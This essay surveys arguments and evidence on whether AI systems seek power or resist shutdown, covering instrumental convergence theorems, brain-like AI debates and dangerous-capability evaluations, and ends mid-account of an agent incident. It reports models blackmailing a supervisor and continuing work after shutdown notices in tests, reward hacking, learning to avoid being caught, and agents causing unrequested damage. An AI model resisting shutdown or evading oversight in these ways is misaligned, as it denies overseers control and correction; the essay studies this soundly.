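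Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want. The last row of the table shows how this uncertainty can help. If the robot believes that the person will use the switch only when the coffee would do harm, perhaps because a guest is allergic to it, a working switch prevents that harm. Disabling it yields an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. But this relies on the robot continuing to treat people's decisions as good evidence. If it became certain that the coffee was harmless, the first row would apply again.

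### Where the debate ended up

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who took part in the discussion, saw that it was no longer about drives. LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to build in an urge to dominate, and Russell agreed that nobody needed to. They disagreed about whether people could specify a machine's objectives well enough and correct them in time.

LeCun was optimistic because societies have long used education and law to correct people and companies whose aims conflict with the common good. He thought machines should be easier to correct, since engineers can change their objectives directly. He mentioned that Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped maximising clicks when bad effects appeared. Russell thought the same case supported his own view, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun eventually suggested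 that they agreed objectives must be updatable, but differed on the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change.

Bengio thought people could reasonably hope to solve this problem, but could not be certain they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's survival was at stake. He also worried that one greedy or careless person could release a dangerous system even if everyone else used proper safeguards.

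LeCun is right that engineers can edit a machine's objective more easily than a person's character. But the coffee robot has the same reason to protect its objective as its switch. If someone reprogrammed it to fetch tea, it would fetch less coffee, so preventing the change serves its current objective. Updating objectives works as a safeguard only if the machine doesn't resist. In 2019 LeCun was also reassured that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but some agents now choose their own steps for hours. His own later design includes built-in drives.

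### The general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 extended this reasoning to nearly all goals. They argued that certain things would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. This claim is now called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

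Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Zador and LeCun made much the same point, that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but they found it reassuring and Bostrom did not. An artificial mind that lacks the urge to dominate might also lack loyalty, concern for its reputation and every other social motive that restrains people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often use the thesis as if it made hostile AI probable, when Bostrom's arguments show only that it is possible. A machine's likely goals depend on how people build and train it.

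Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper published in its final form in 2021, turned part of the convergence thesis into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3,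 because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

Turner and colleagues derive their result about shutdown by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can go left, which shuts it down for good, or right, where it can settle in any of three rooms. It maximises only its long-run average reward, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. Four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the assignments. With 1,000 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in all but about one in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once by going left or reach thousands of different outcomes by staying alive. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's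 usual score.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and optimal behaviour. It also gives equal weight to every way of swapping the rewards, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good ones. They say they do not yet know formally when agents that seek power would take it from others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour.

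Later theorems try to describe trained systems more closely, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the assumptions of two of them. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. If neither shutdown nor some other lasting state came up in training, a reward function fits the training equally well when the rewards for those two states are swapped, so functions that favour shutdown can easily be outnumbered by functions that don't. Thorstad replies that, if this assumption were true, training could not teach an agent anything about new situations. But a person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly.

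Elliott Thornley proved the second theorem in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad compares such an agent with his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. An agent that cared about people's wishes might similarly accept a request to shut down. Caring about people's wishes in this way resembles LeCun's safeguard, but Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to be averse to interfering with the button.

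### How strong is the pull?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that something is useful to have, and that it is worth pursuing. The first can be true when the second is false. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail.

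Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about how things happen. He proves that in a single decision her desires are as likely to favour one option over another as the reverse. When one decision leads to more decisions, he finds three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- She tends to choose acts that allow more choices later.
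- In many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

The last bias is toward Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose that she can choose freely between prizes a and b if she keeps them, but that changing them would lead her to choose a. She then compares the better of two outcomes (keeping her desires and getting a, or keeping them and getting b) with a third (changing them and getting a). If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two times in three.

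The bias towards more choices agrees with Turner's theorem, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and get the same choice again if she survives. Roulette can lead to more choices, so random desires will usually favour it even though it might kill her. He also points out that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

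Another of his examples resembles Russell's coffee robot. If Sia wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving herself would just delay her. Russell's robot has almost the same goal, but it also faces a person who may switch it off. An intelligent agent with a goal will protect itself only if it also expects interference and has an easy enough way to prevent it.

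This greatly weakens broad claims about "almost any goal", but it doesn't remove the worry. Gallow accepts that a bias towards keeping one's desires may make Sia unlikely to let people shut her down to change them, which is the kind of correction LeCun relies on. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this bias, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Random desires are also a poor model of a trained system. Gallow grants them for the sake of argument, but he thinks it fair to suggest that training for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than the alternatives.

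An agent can also want some power without wanting to eliminate everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state may seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people. An AI system that gave even modest weight to human welfare might similarly stop well short of catastrophe.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the usual argument for existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each.

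The premise about control concerns human-like general intelligence at a much higher level, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. A general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and change them for ethical reasons, as people sometimes do, so it might not be compatible with every goal. A system with only instrumental intelligence, like a chess program, may have no way to deal with anything beyond the chessboard.

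Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent AI that wants to win at Go. People who worry about AI assume that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they never seem to consider that it might also realise that killing is bad. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the AI could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

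Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a machine could consider whether killing is bad, but would need a standard by which to judge. If its only standard is the number of Go games it wins, it would conclude that killing is not bad. A machine that wants only paperclips might wonder whether to protect ecosystems instead, but it would judge each goal by how many paperclips it leads to, and would usually keep the one it has. If it switched because of some deeper standard, paperclips were never its final goal. Häggström allows exceptions. For example, the machine would change its goal if a more powerful machine promised it a mountain of paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused.

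Häggström's reply answers the charge about two meanings. A chess program is harmless because it deals with only one environment, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence covers a wide range of environments without specifying which goals are good. But he assumes the machine has a single final goal and judges everything by it. People don't seem to work this way, and it is unclear whether language models do. He also leaves open whether moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, is correct. If it is, a very intelligent machine might have another standard to judge by. Müller and Cannon accept that an instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

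### Do present models resist shutdown?

Researchers have begun to test whether a machine needs human drives to seek power or survival. In a 2025 experiment with fictional e-mails, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled a plan to shut it down.

Thorstad describes the largest study so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over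 every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

At least four explanations are possible:

- **A survival drive.** The model has somehow acquired a wish to go on existing.
- **An instrumental goal.** Like the coffee robot, it avoids shutdown because it has a task to finish.
- **Conflicting instructions.** The model has to solve the problems and also accept a shutdown, and it misjudges which matters more.
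- **Imitation.** Its training text contains many stories about machines that fight for their lives, and it continues the familiar plot.

A team at Google DeepMind tested the third explanation in 2025. When the team told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A survival drive should have made the models resist more, so this result is evidence against one. The second explanation is harder to separate from the third, because a clear instruction to shut down also changes what the model is trying to achieve.

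Imitation of stories explains the blackmail test better than the mathematics test, because an affair, a deadline and a threatened computer resemble a film plot more than a list of problems does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. But recognising a scenario as a story may also make a model behave better. In Anthropic's similar test of Sonnet 4.5, the model resorted to blackmail only after researchers suppressed its internal signs that the scenario was fake.

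The experiments therefore provide little evidence that models have a human-like fear of death. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's study involved one kind of task with no serious harm at stake, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer. He concludes that people should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them, but that the results provide little evidence about whether a system would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. Still, if clearer instructions reduced resistance to 2 per cent of runs, there would be 20,000 cases in a million runs. And if a model with access to a real e-mail account blackmailed someone, the victim would be harmed just as much even if the model had copied the behaviour from a story.

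## Whether only a brain-like learner would be dangerous

The arguments about drives assume that one part of a mind can do the thinking while another supplies the motives. Jeff Hawkins and Steven Byrnes both think the human brain is divided roughly this way, but they draw opposite conclusions. Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and the brain-research company Numenta, thinks that a machine with only the thinking part would not threaten humanity's survival. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks that a capable machine would need both parts and would be ruthless by default.

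### Hawkins's map

In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins separates the neocortex, which makes up about 70 per cent of the human brain, from the older regions underneath. He thinks the neocortex consists of about 150,000 columns of neurons, each of which learns its own models of objects. When someone reaches into a bag and touches a cup, the columns for different fingers each produce a guess about the object, and a process like voting selects one. The older regions control breathing and produce hunger, fear and anger.

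Hawkins compares what the neocortex learns to a map, which shows how to get to a town but provides no motive for going there. He concludes that a machine with only an artificial neocortex would have no wish to survive, multiply or rule. He accepts that a useful machine also needs goals and some built-in behaviour, but people would choose these and could leave out the dangerous ones. He also considers a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal too far. He argues that this would end in catastrophe only if the machine obeyed its first instruction but ignored later ones, and also seized so many resources that nobody could stop it. He thinks both are improbable.

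The map comparison is a good argument that knowledge doesn't create goals. But it is much less reassuring once somebody gives the machine a goal, because a capable machine may then have an instrumental reason to ignore later instructions, as Russell's coffee robot did.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Byrnes's learning system includes the neocortex, which Hawkins singles out, as well as the hippocampus, the cerebellum and several other regions. He thinks it starts life knowing almost nothing. His steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes build it to train the learning system with rewards, such as pleasure from eating when hungry, and punishments, such as pain.

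Hawkins thinks the model of the world comes first and people can attach goals to it. Byrnes thinks that rewards have to shape all of a brain-like machine's behaviour. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that without strong learning from reward, such a machine would do little more than writhe around. So he could agree that an artificial neocortex alone would be harmless, but only because it couldn't do anything useful.

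He expects the machine to use some form of actor-critic reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates the value of each situation, meaning how much reward is likely to follow. After each step the system calculates a prediction error:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

As in Turner's definition of power, the discount makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a hungry monkey is in a corridor, a situation it values at 0.5. It opens a door and finds a scrap of fruit worth 0.2 and a view of a full fruit tree, a situation it values at 1. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.6, which is positive because the situation turned out better than the critic had predicted. If the critic corrects a tenth of the error at a time, it raises the value of the corridor from 0.5 to 0.56. The actor becomes more likely to open that door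 next time.

Byrnes adds a world model. With it, someone who has burned a hand on a stove can imagine picking up a pot with and without oven gloves, and the critic favours the plan with gloves. LeCun's design also has a critic and built-in costs. Byrnes doesn't claim to know the full algorithm, but he says its safety problems would resemble MuZero's more than a language model's. MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns its own model of each game.

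### What dopamine neurons show

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice, sometimes after a signal such as a light. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the neurons' firing matched the prediction error closely. The table gives the juice a reward of 1 and keeps the discount at 0.9:

| Event | Prediction error | Firing of the neurons |
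|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| A light comes on that the monkey has learned to associate with juice | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Burst |
| The expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Dip |

Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue they would normally have ignored, as if the reward had been a surprise.

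But dopamine neurons also respond to novelty, movement and sometimes unpleasant events, which the simple formula doesn't cover. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues found that dopamine release in mice fitted a different theory better, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it. There is still good evidence that brains use something like a prediction error in some of their learning, but it doesn't show that one actor-critic system runs all human thought, or that a machine built that way would be ruthless.

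### Why ruthlessness would be the default

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI without social instincts would be ruthless. In his example, a man called Ahmed is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts can learn that queuing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue if they like ice cream. They can also learn what Ahmed wants, but nothing they learn makes them care whether he gets it, just as hunters can understand that an animal is afraid and still shoot it. Most people do care a little, and they also want to fit in. Byrnes thinks these feelings come from special rewards in the steering system, and that a machine without those rewards would treat people as useful or inconvenient objects.

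A programmer could try to reward kindness, but nobody knows how to write code that does this. Programs trained by reward often exploit gaps between what the programmer wrote and meant. One paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. If people punish a machine for the bad behaviour they notice, it may learn either not to behave badly or not to get caught, and Byrnes expects the second.

The critic can also wrongly approve a plan that would later bring a penalty, such as rewriting the machine's own rewards, and the correction would come too late.

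This is a strong argument that understanding people does not lead to caring about them. It is weaker as a prediction that machines will be ruthless, because that depends on which rewards designers find. People are brain-like learners, and most are not ruthless towards everyone around them. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a solution exists, and guesses that the human genome encodes compassion and respect for norms in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He is trying to work out what those lines are.

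### Why he expects language models to fall short

Language models get most of their abilities differently, from training to predict text. Byrnes calls this imitative learning and says brains have nothing like it, since watching a dancer does not automatically move the watcher's legs. He thinks language models are mostly nice because they copy people, who are mostly nice in writing.

He attributes 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitation. This figure describes how much imitation explains and is not a forecast. His partly invented example is a hard mathematical proof that an untrained model might have one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing. Imitation, in the form of learning to predict text, raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, and later training raises it to 30 per cent. Imitation therefore doubles the chance about 156 times and later training about 8 times, so even on his own numbers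 imitation contributes 95 per cent of the doublings.

Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models would never reach superintelligence, meaning the ability to work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, but he stated this as a belief and did not defend it there. His reasons elsewhere concern learning over long periods. Human societies produce new ideas, keep the ones that work, and build on them. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models could invent new sciences if they were shut away for thousands of years without new training data. Their context windows would be too small to hold all the new knowledge, and training on their own conclusions would gradually lock in their mistakes.

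In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" because language models may keep improving at many things, as chess engines have. He now claims only that some human abilities will stay out of their reach. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he was confident that language models could not wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy, but he only leaned towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity at all. He wants far more people to work on that risk. His position is much less reassuring than a claim that language models will level off before they become dangerous.

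### A superintelligence on a small computer

He worries more about a later, brain-like system. He argues that the human cortex uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, and that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. Humans developed farming, science and rockets with that one design, without a redesign for each task. So there may be a fairly simple learning method that researchers haven't yet found.

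Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level and run it at human speed, and that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use more hardware, perhaps ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At around 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would need about 23 days at full speed. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to build a superintelligence, and governments could not control its development by monitoring large data centres.

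He also thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence will take no more than 30 person-years of further research, over about two years. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which learned without human examples. Once researchers had done the hard work of getting such a program to play as well as a skilled person, they needed little more to make it far better than people.

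These are his main stated forecasts:

- **June 2025:** superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", with the caveat that nobody knows. He also called it wildly over-optimistic to put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent or less.
- **February 2026:** a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, if he had to pick a number.

Neither figure comes from a calculation.

### Have coding agents changed the picture?

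By February 2026 coding agents could do work that had taken programmers days. Byrnes had not installed one, but he believed the reports and admitted that he would probably have been surprised by what language models could do. He attributed much of the progress to the huge amount of code online and to the billions of dollars AI companies spend on specialised training. He also said that the good behaviour of Anthropic's Claude was not evidence either way about a more powerful, brain-like AI.

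One objection is that agents could work around the missing ability to learn. A commenter imagined a million copies of a model each gathering a week's experience, which would then be used to train the next model. Byrnes replied that errors would build up over the generations. Another commenter pointed out that the copies could run experiments and check their results with people before anyone used them for training. This answer is reasonable where feedback is clear, as in software, but less convincing for ideas that take decades to prove right or wrong.

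Byrnes said in the interview that language models were better at imitating what people do in minutes, or perhaps hours, than what they do in days or weeks. The reports from November 2026 of agents finishing week-long tasks are evidence against this, although those tasks did not require founding a new science.

### The reinforcement learning already in language models

Developers now also train language models by rewarding results that can be checked automatically, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Byrnes estimates that this takes about 20 per cent of training computation, though he has no reliable source. He argues that it provides far less information than imitation, because a model may write thousands of words to earn one reward but can learn from every word of the text it imitates.

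Byrnes cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which models without reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it, if they had up to about 1,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues reported the opposite in the same year, finding problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning. Byrnes replies that such a problem might need 20 correct steps in a row. A model with a 10 per cent chance at each step would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, while one with a 95 per cent chance would succeed about 36 per cent of the time, so the training could have made known steps more reliable without teaching new ones. He concedes that these studies used older, open models and may not apply to the best current systems.

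*RL in Name Only* (2025) partly supports him, arguing that the usual mathematical description of this training is so simplified that it doesn't really need reinforcement learning's machinery. GRPO, the method the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, also has no separate critic and instead compares the scores of several answers to the same question.

The best reply to Byrnes is that the amount of information is a poor measure of danger. A commenter on his 2026 post noted that knowing which French towns or Norwegian pastries exist takes many facts, while a model's goals might take up very little information and matter much more. Byrnes broadly agreed. He also thinks that more training with rewards will dilute the niceness models get from imitation, and that recent models' lying and cheating are early signs of this. A language model could therefore become dangerous without resembling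 a brain.

### Would such a jump be plausible?

Technologies that could make a lot of money rarely advance suddenly, because people have usually built and sold weaker versions first. Byrnes accepts this but gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize. If the recent proof found with Claude's help holds up, it will show that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but also that language models can help find one. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, like search engines, but not to discover the new method on their own.

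One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that early brain-like systems would be inefficient, so someone would run one in an enormous data centre. There it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would make progress smoother. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to far beyond any human player. Another commenter adds that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm should be useful on its own.

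Byrnes answers that the parts may be useful to an animal long before they let a machine do anything that language models can't already do. He also thinks that mixing in imitation would hold a brain-like learner back. A person who hears something she doesn't understand learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it. His answer explains why a brain-like system might go unnoticed for years, but not why its remaining problems would take only 30 person-years to solve. Language models also rest on a fairly simple idea, but still took many years of work.

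### Doubts about the division of the brain

Many neuroscientists reject the idea that evolution placed a rational new brain on top of an emotional old one. Fish and reptiles also have forebrains, and in people the cortex and the regions beneath it constantly exchange signals, including during emotion. This is a problem for Hawkins, who describes the brain as having old and new parts. Byrnes says he divides the brain by what it learns and what the genes specify, not by age. His version avoids the objection about evolution, but it still requires the two kinds of circuit to be fairly separate.

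The claim that the cortex is uniform is also disputed. In experiments on young ferrets, researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and it learned to process vision. But its visual maps were less orderly than normal ones, and cortical regions differ in their layers and connections from early in development. Even if the cortex uses one algorithm, AI researchers may already have much of it. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, has written that researchers have worked out many of the cortex's secrets through machine-learning models. Another commenter on Byrnes's post, who had modelled the deeper regions of the brain, thought that language models mainly lacked an equivalent of those regions. If so, a dangerous system might be a language model with some additions.

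### What would count against each view

Hawkins and Byrnes did not state all of these predictions in this form, but they follow from their arguments:

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins: knowledge supplies no goals | A system that only models the world does not seek power or survival | Such a system does so although nobody gave it a goal |
| Hawkins: people can correct the goals they supply | Machines keep accepting new instructions as they become more capable | Capable machines often resist clear new instructions |
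| Byrnes: language models can't keep building new knowledge | Left alone for months, they make little progress in a field they have invented | They found a new field and keep extending it |
| Byrnes: rewards dilute niceness | More training with rewards brings more deception, unless developers counteract it | Models with far more of this training stay honest when nobody is watching |
| Byrnes: a brain-like system will arrive suddenly and need little hardware | It goes from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years | It needs giant data centres, or improves slowly through the human range |

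Byrnes also suggested two smaller tests in February 2026. He expected that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He also expected that a fast language model given a joystick, an oddly shaped robot and a month to practise would control the robot badly without reinforcement learning, while people would usually improve within hours.

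The results so far are mixed. Several models kept working after being told they would be shut down, which counts against Hawkins's confidence, although clear instructions stopped most of this. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which is some evidence against Byrnes's view that language models can't work out anything new. But the games were short, and his claim is about knowledge that builds up over months or years.

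His forecast of a sudden jump is the hardest to test. In 2025 he gave a range that extends to 2050, and he expects the decisive research to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds. Several more years without a brain-like system would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast.

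## Which mental abilities dangerous capabilities use

Hawkins and Byrnes argue mainly about machines that nobody has built yet. Language models can already do parts of some very harmful tasks, and testing them on these tasks gives more direct evidence about which mental abilities the harm requires.

Alongside their definition of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. Four of them are dangerous in fairly obvious ways:

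- **Pandemic AI** can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can design and carry out sophisticated attacks, in many stages, on critical infrastructure such as energy grids.
- **Self-sustaining AI** can run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can do all the work of AI research and development without people, and so produce much more advanced systems.

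These definitions describe results without specifying what kind of mind produces them. They are also strict, so a system that guides a person through half the work of making a pathogen isn't a pandemic AI, though it could still contribute to a catastrophe. The list leaves out mass persuasion, which could do great political harm.

### Matching harms to abilities

The table below is the author's own analysis. "Central" means an attempt would probably fail without the ability, "helps" means the ability makes success easier, and "little" means it hardly matters. An ability counts wherever it comes from, so saved notes count as lasting memory and a human helper's hands count as physical skill. The first eight rows condense Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and the author added the last two.

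| Ability | Cyber attack | Mass persuasion | Pandemic pathogen | Running without people | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and its retrieval | Central | Central | Central | Helps | Central |
| Reading and writing | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Mathematics | Helps | Little | Helps | Little | Central |
| Reasoning and planning | Central | Helps | Central | Central | Central |
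| Working memory | Central | Helps | Central | Central | Central |
| Lasting memory | Helps | Little | Helps | Central | Central |
| Vision and hearing | Little | Little | Helps | Little | Little |
| Speed | Helps | Central | Little | Helps | Helps |
| Physical skill | Little | Little | Central | Helps | Little |
| Motives of its own | Little | Little | Little | Helps | Little |

Cyber attacks and persuasion rely mostly on abilities in which GPT-5 already scored well in 2025, such as knowledge and writing. It scored zero for long-term storage, which matters most in the last two columns, where the work takes months. Motives matter little in most columns because a person can supply the goal, and even self-defence can be just a means to a goal.

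### Cyber attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's results from May, it succeeded in 6 of 10.

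The task uses knowledge of software, careful reading of what each command returns, and planning. The model also has to keep track of what it has found, which it can do with its context window and notes, because a password from an early step may open something much later. It doesn't need eyesight or hearing, and it doesn't need a motive because the testers supplied the goal.

A success rate of 3 in 10 would be useless in most jobs, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent and failure costs nothing, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is:

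1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If each attempt has a 6 in 10 chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99. In a real attack, however, a defender who notices the first attempt can block the rest. AISI's network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can attack a weakly defended network from start to finish, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a well-defended power grid.

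### Persuasion

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were still more persuasive when the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

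The experiments suggest that such a system wins because it can produce more information in less time, rather than because it understands people unusually well. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. Since this comparison combined coaching with limits on the AI, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The system did not need lasting memory, because each conversation could stand alone. It also did not need to believe what it wrote or care about the result. But the participants had agreed to read the messages. A political campaign first has to get people's attention, and its opponents can use the same systems. The evidence that AI can persuade individuals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could sway a whole country.

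### Biology

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. About four people (5.2 per cent) in the first group completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant.

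The language models contained a great deal of biological knowledge, but novices still had to do the laboratory work themselves. Much of laboratory skill is procedural memory, which written answers convey poorly.

With so few successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have slightly lowered people's chances or more than doubled them. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

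### Running alone and doing AI research

A self-sustaining system has to keep succeeding. Suppose it has to pay for its computers, repair its software and avoid detection every day, and has a 99 per cent chance of doing all three each day. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6 per cent. At 99.9 per cent a day, it is about 69 per cent. A failure rate that barely slows a hacker would therefore usually stop a self-sustaining system, unless it could make enough copies of itself to replace the ones that failed.

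In 2025 AISI tested models on the separate skills that a self-sustaining system would need. The models could rent computing power from cloud companies, for example, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

Recursive AI needs the widest range of abilities, including judgement about which ideas are worth months of work. The six models METR tested made little progress on this kind of work, perhaps partly because their memory was poor. But AI research may need less lasting memory than the table suggests if the system can train a successor on its results.

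### An attack that nobody ordered

A person chose the goal in all these tests, but in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents did real damage that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

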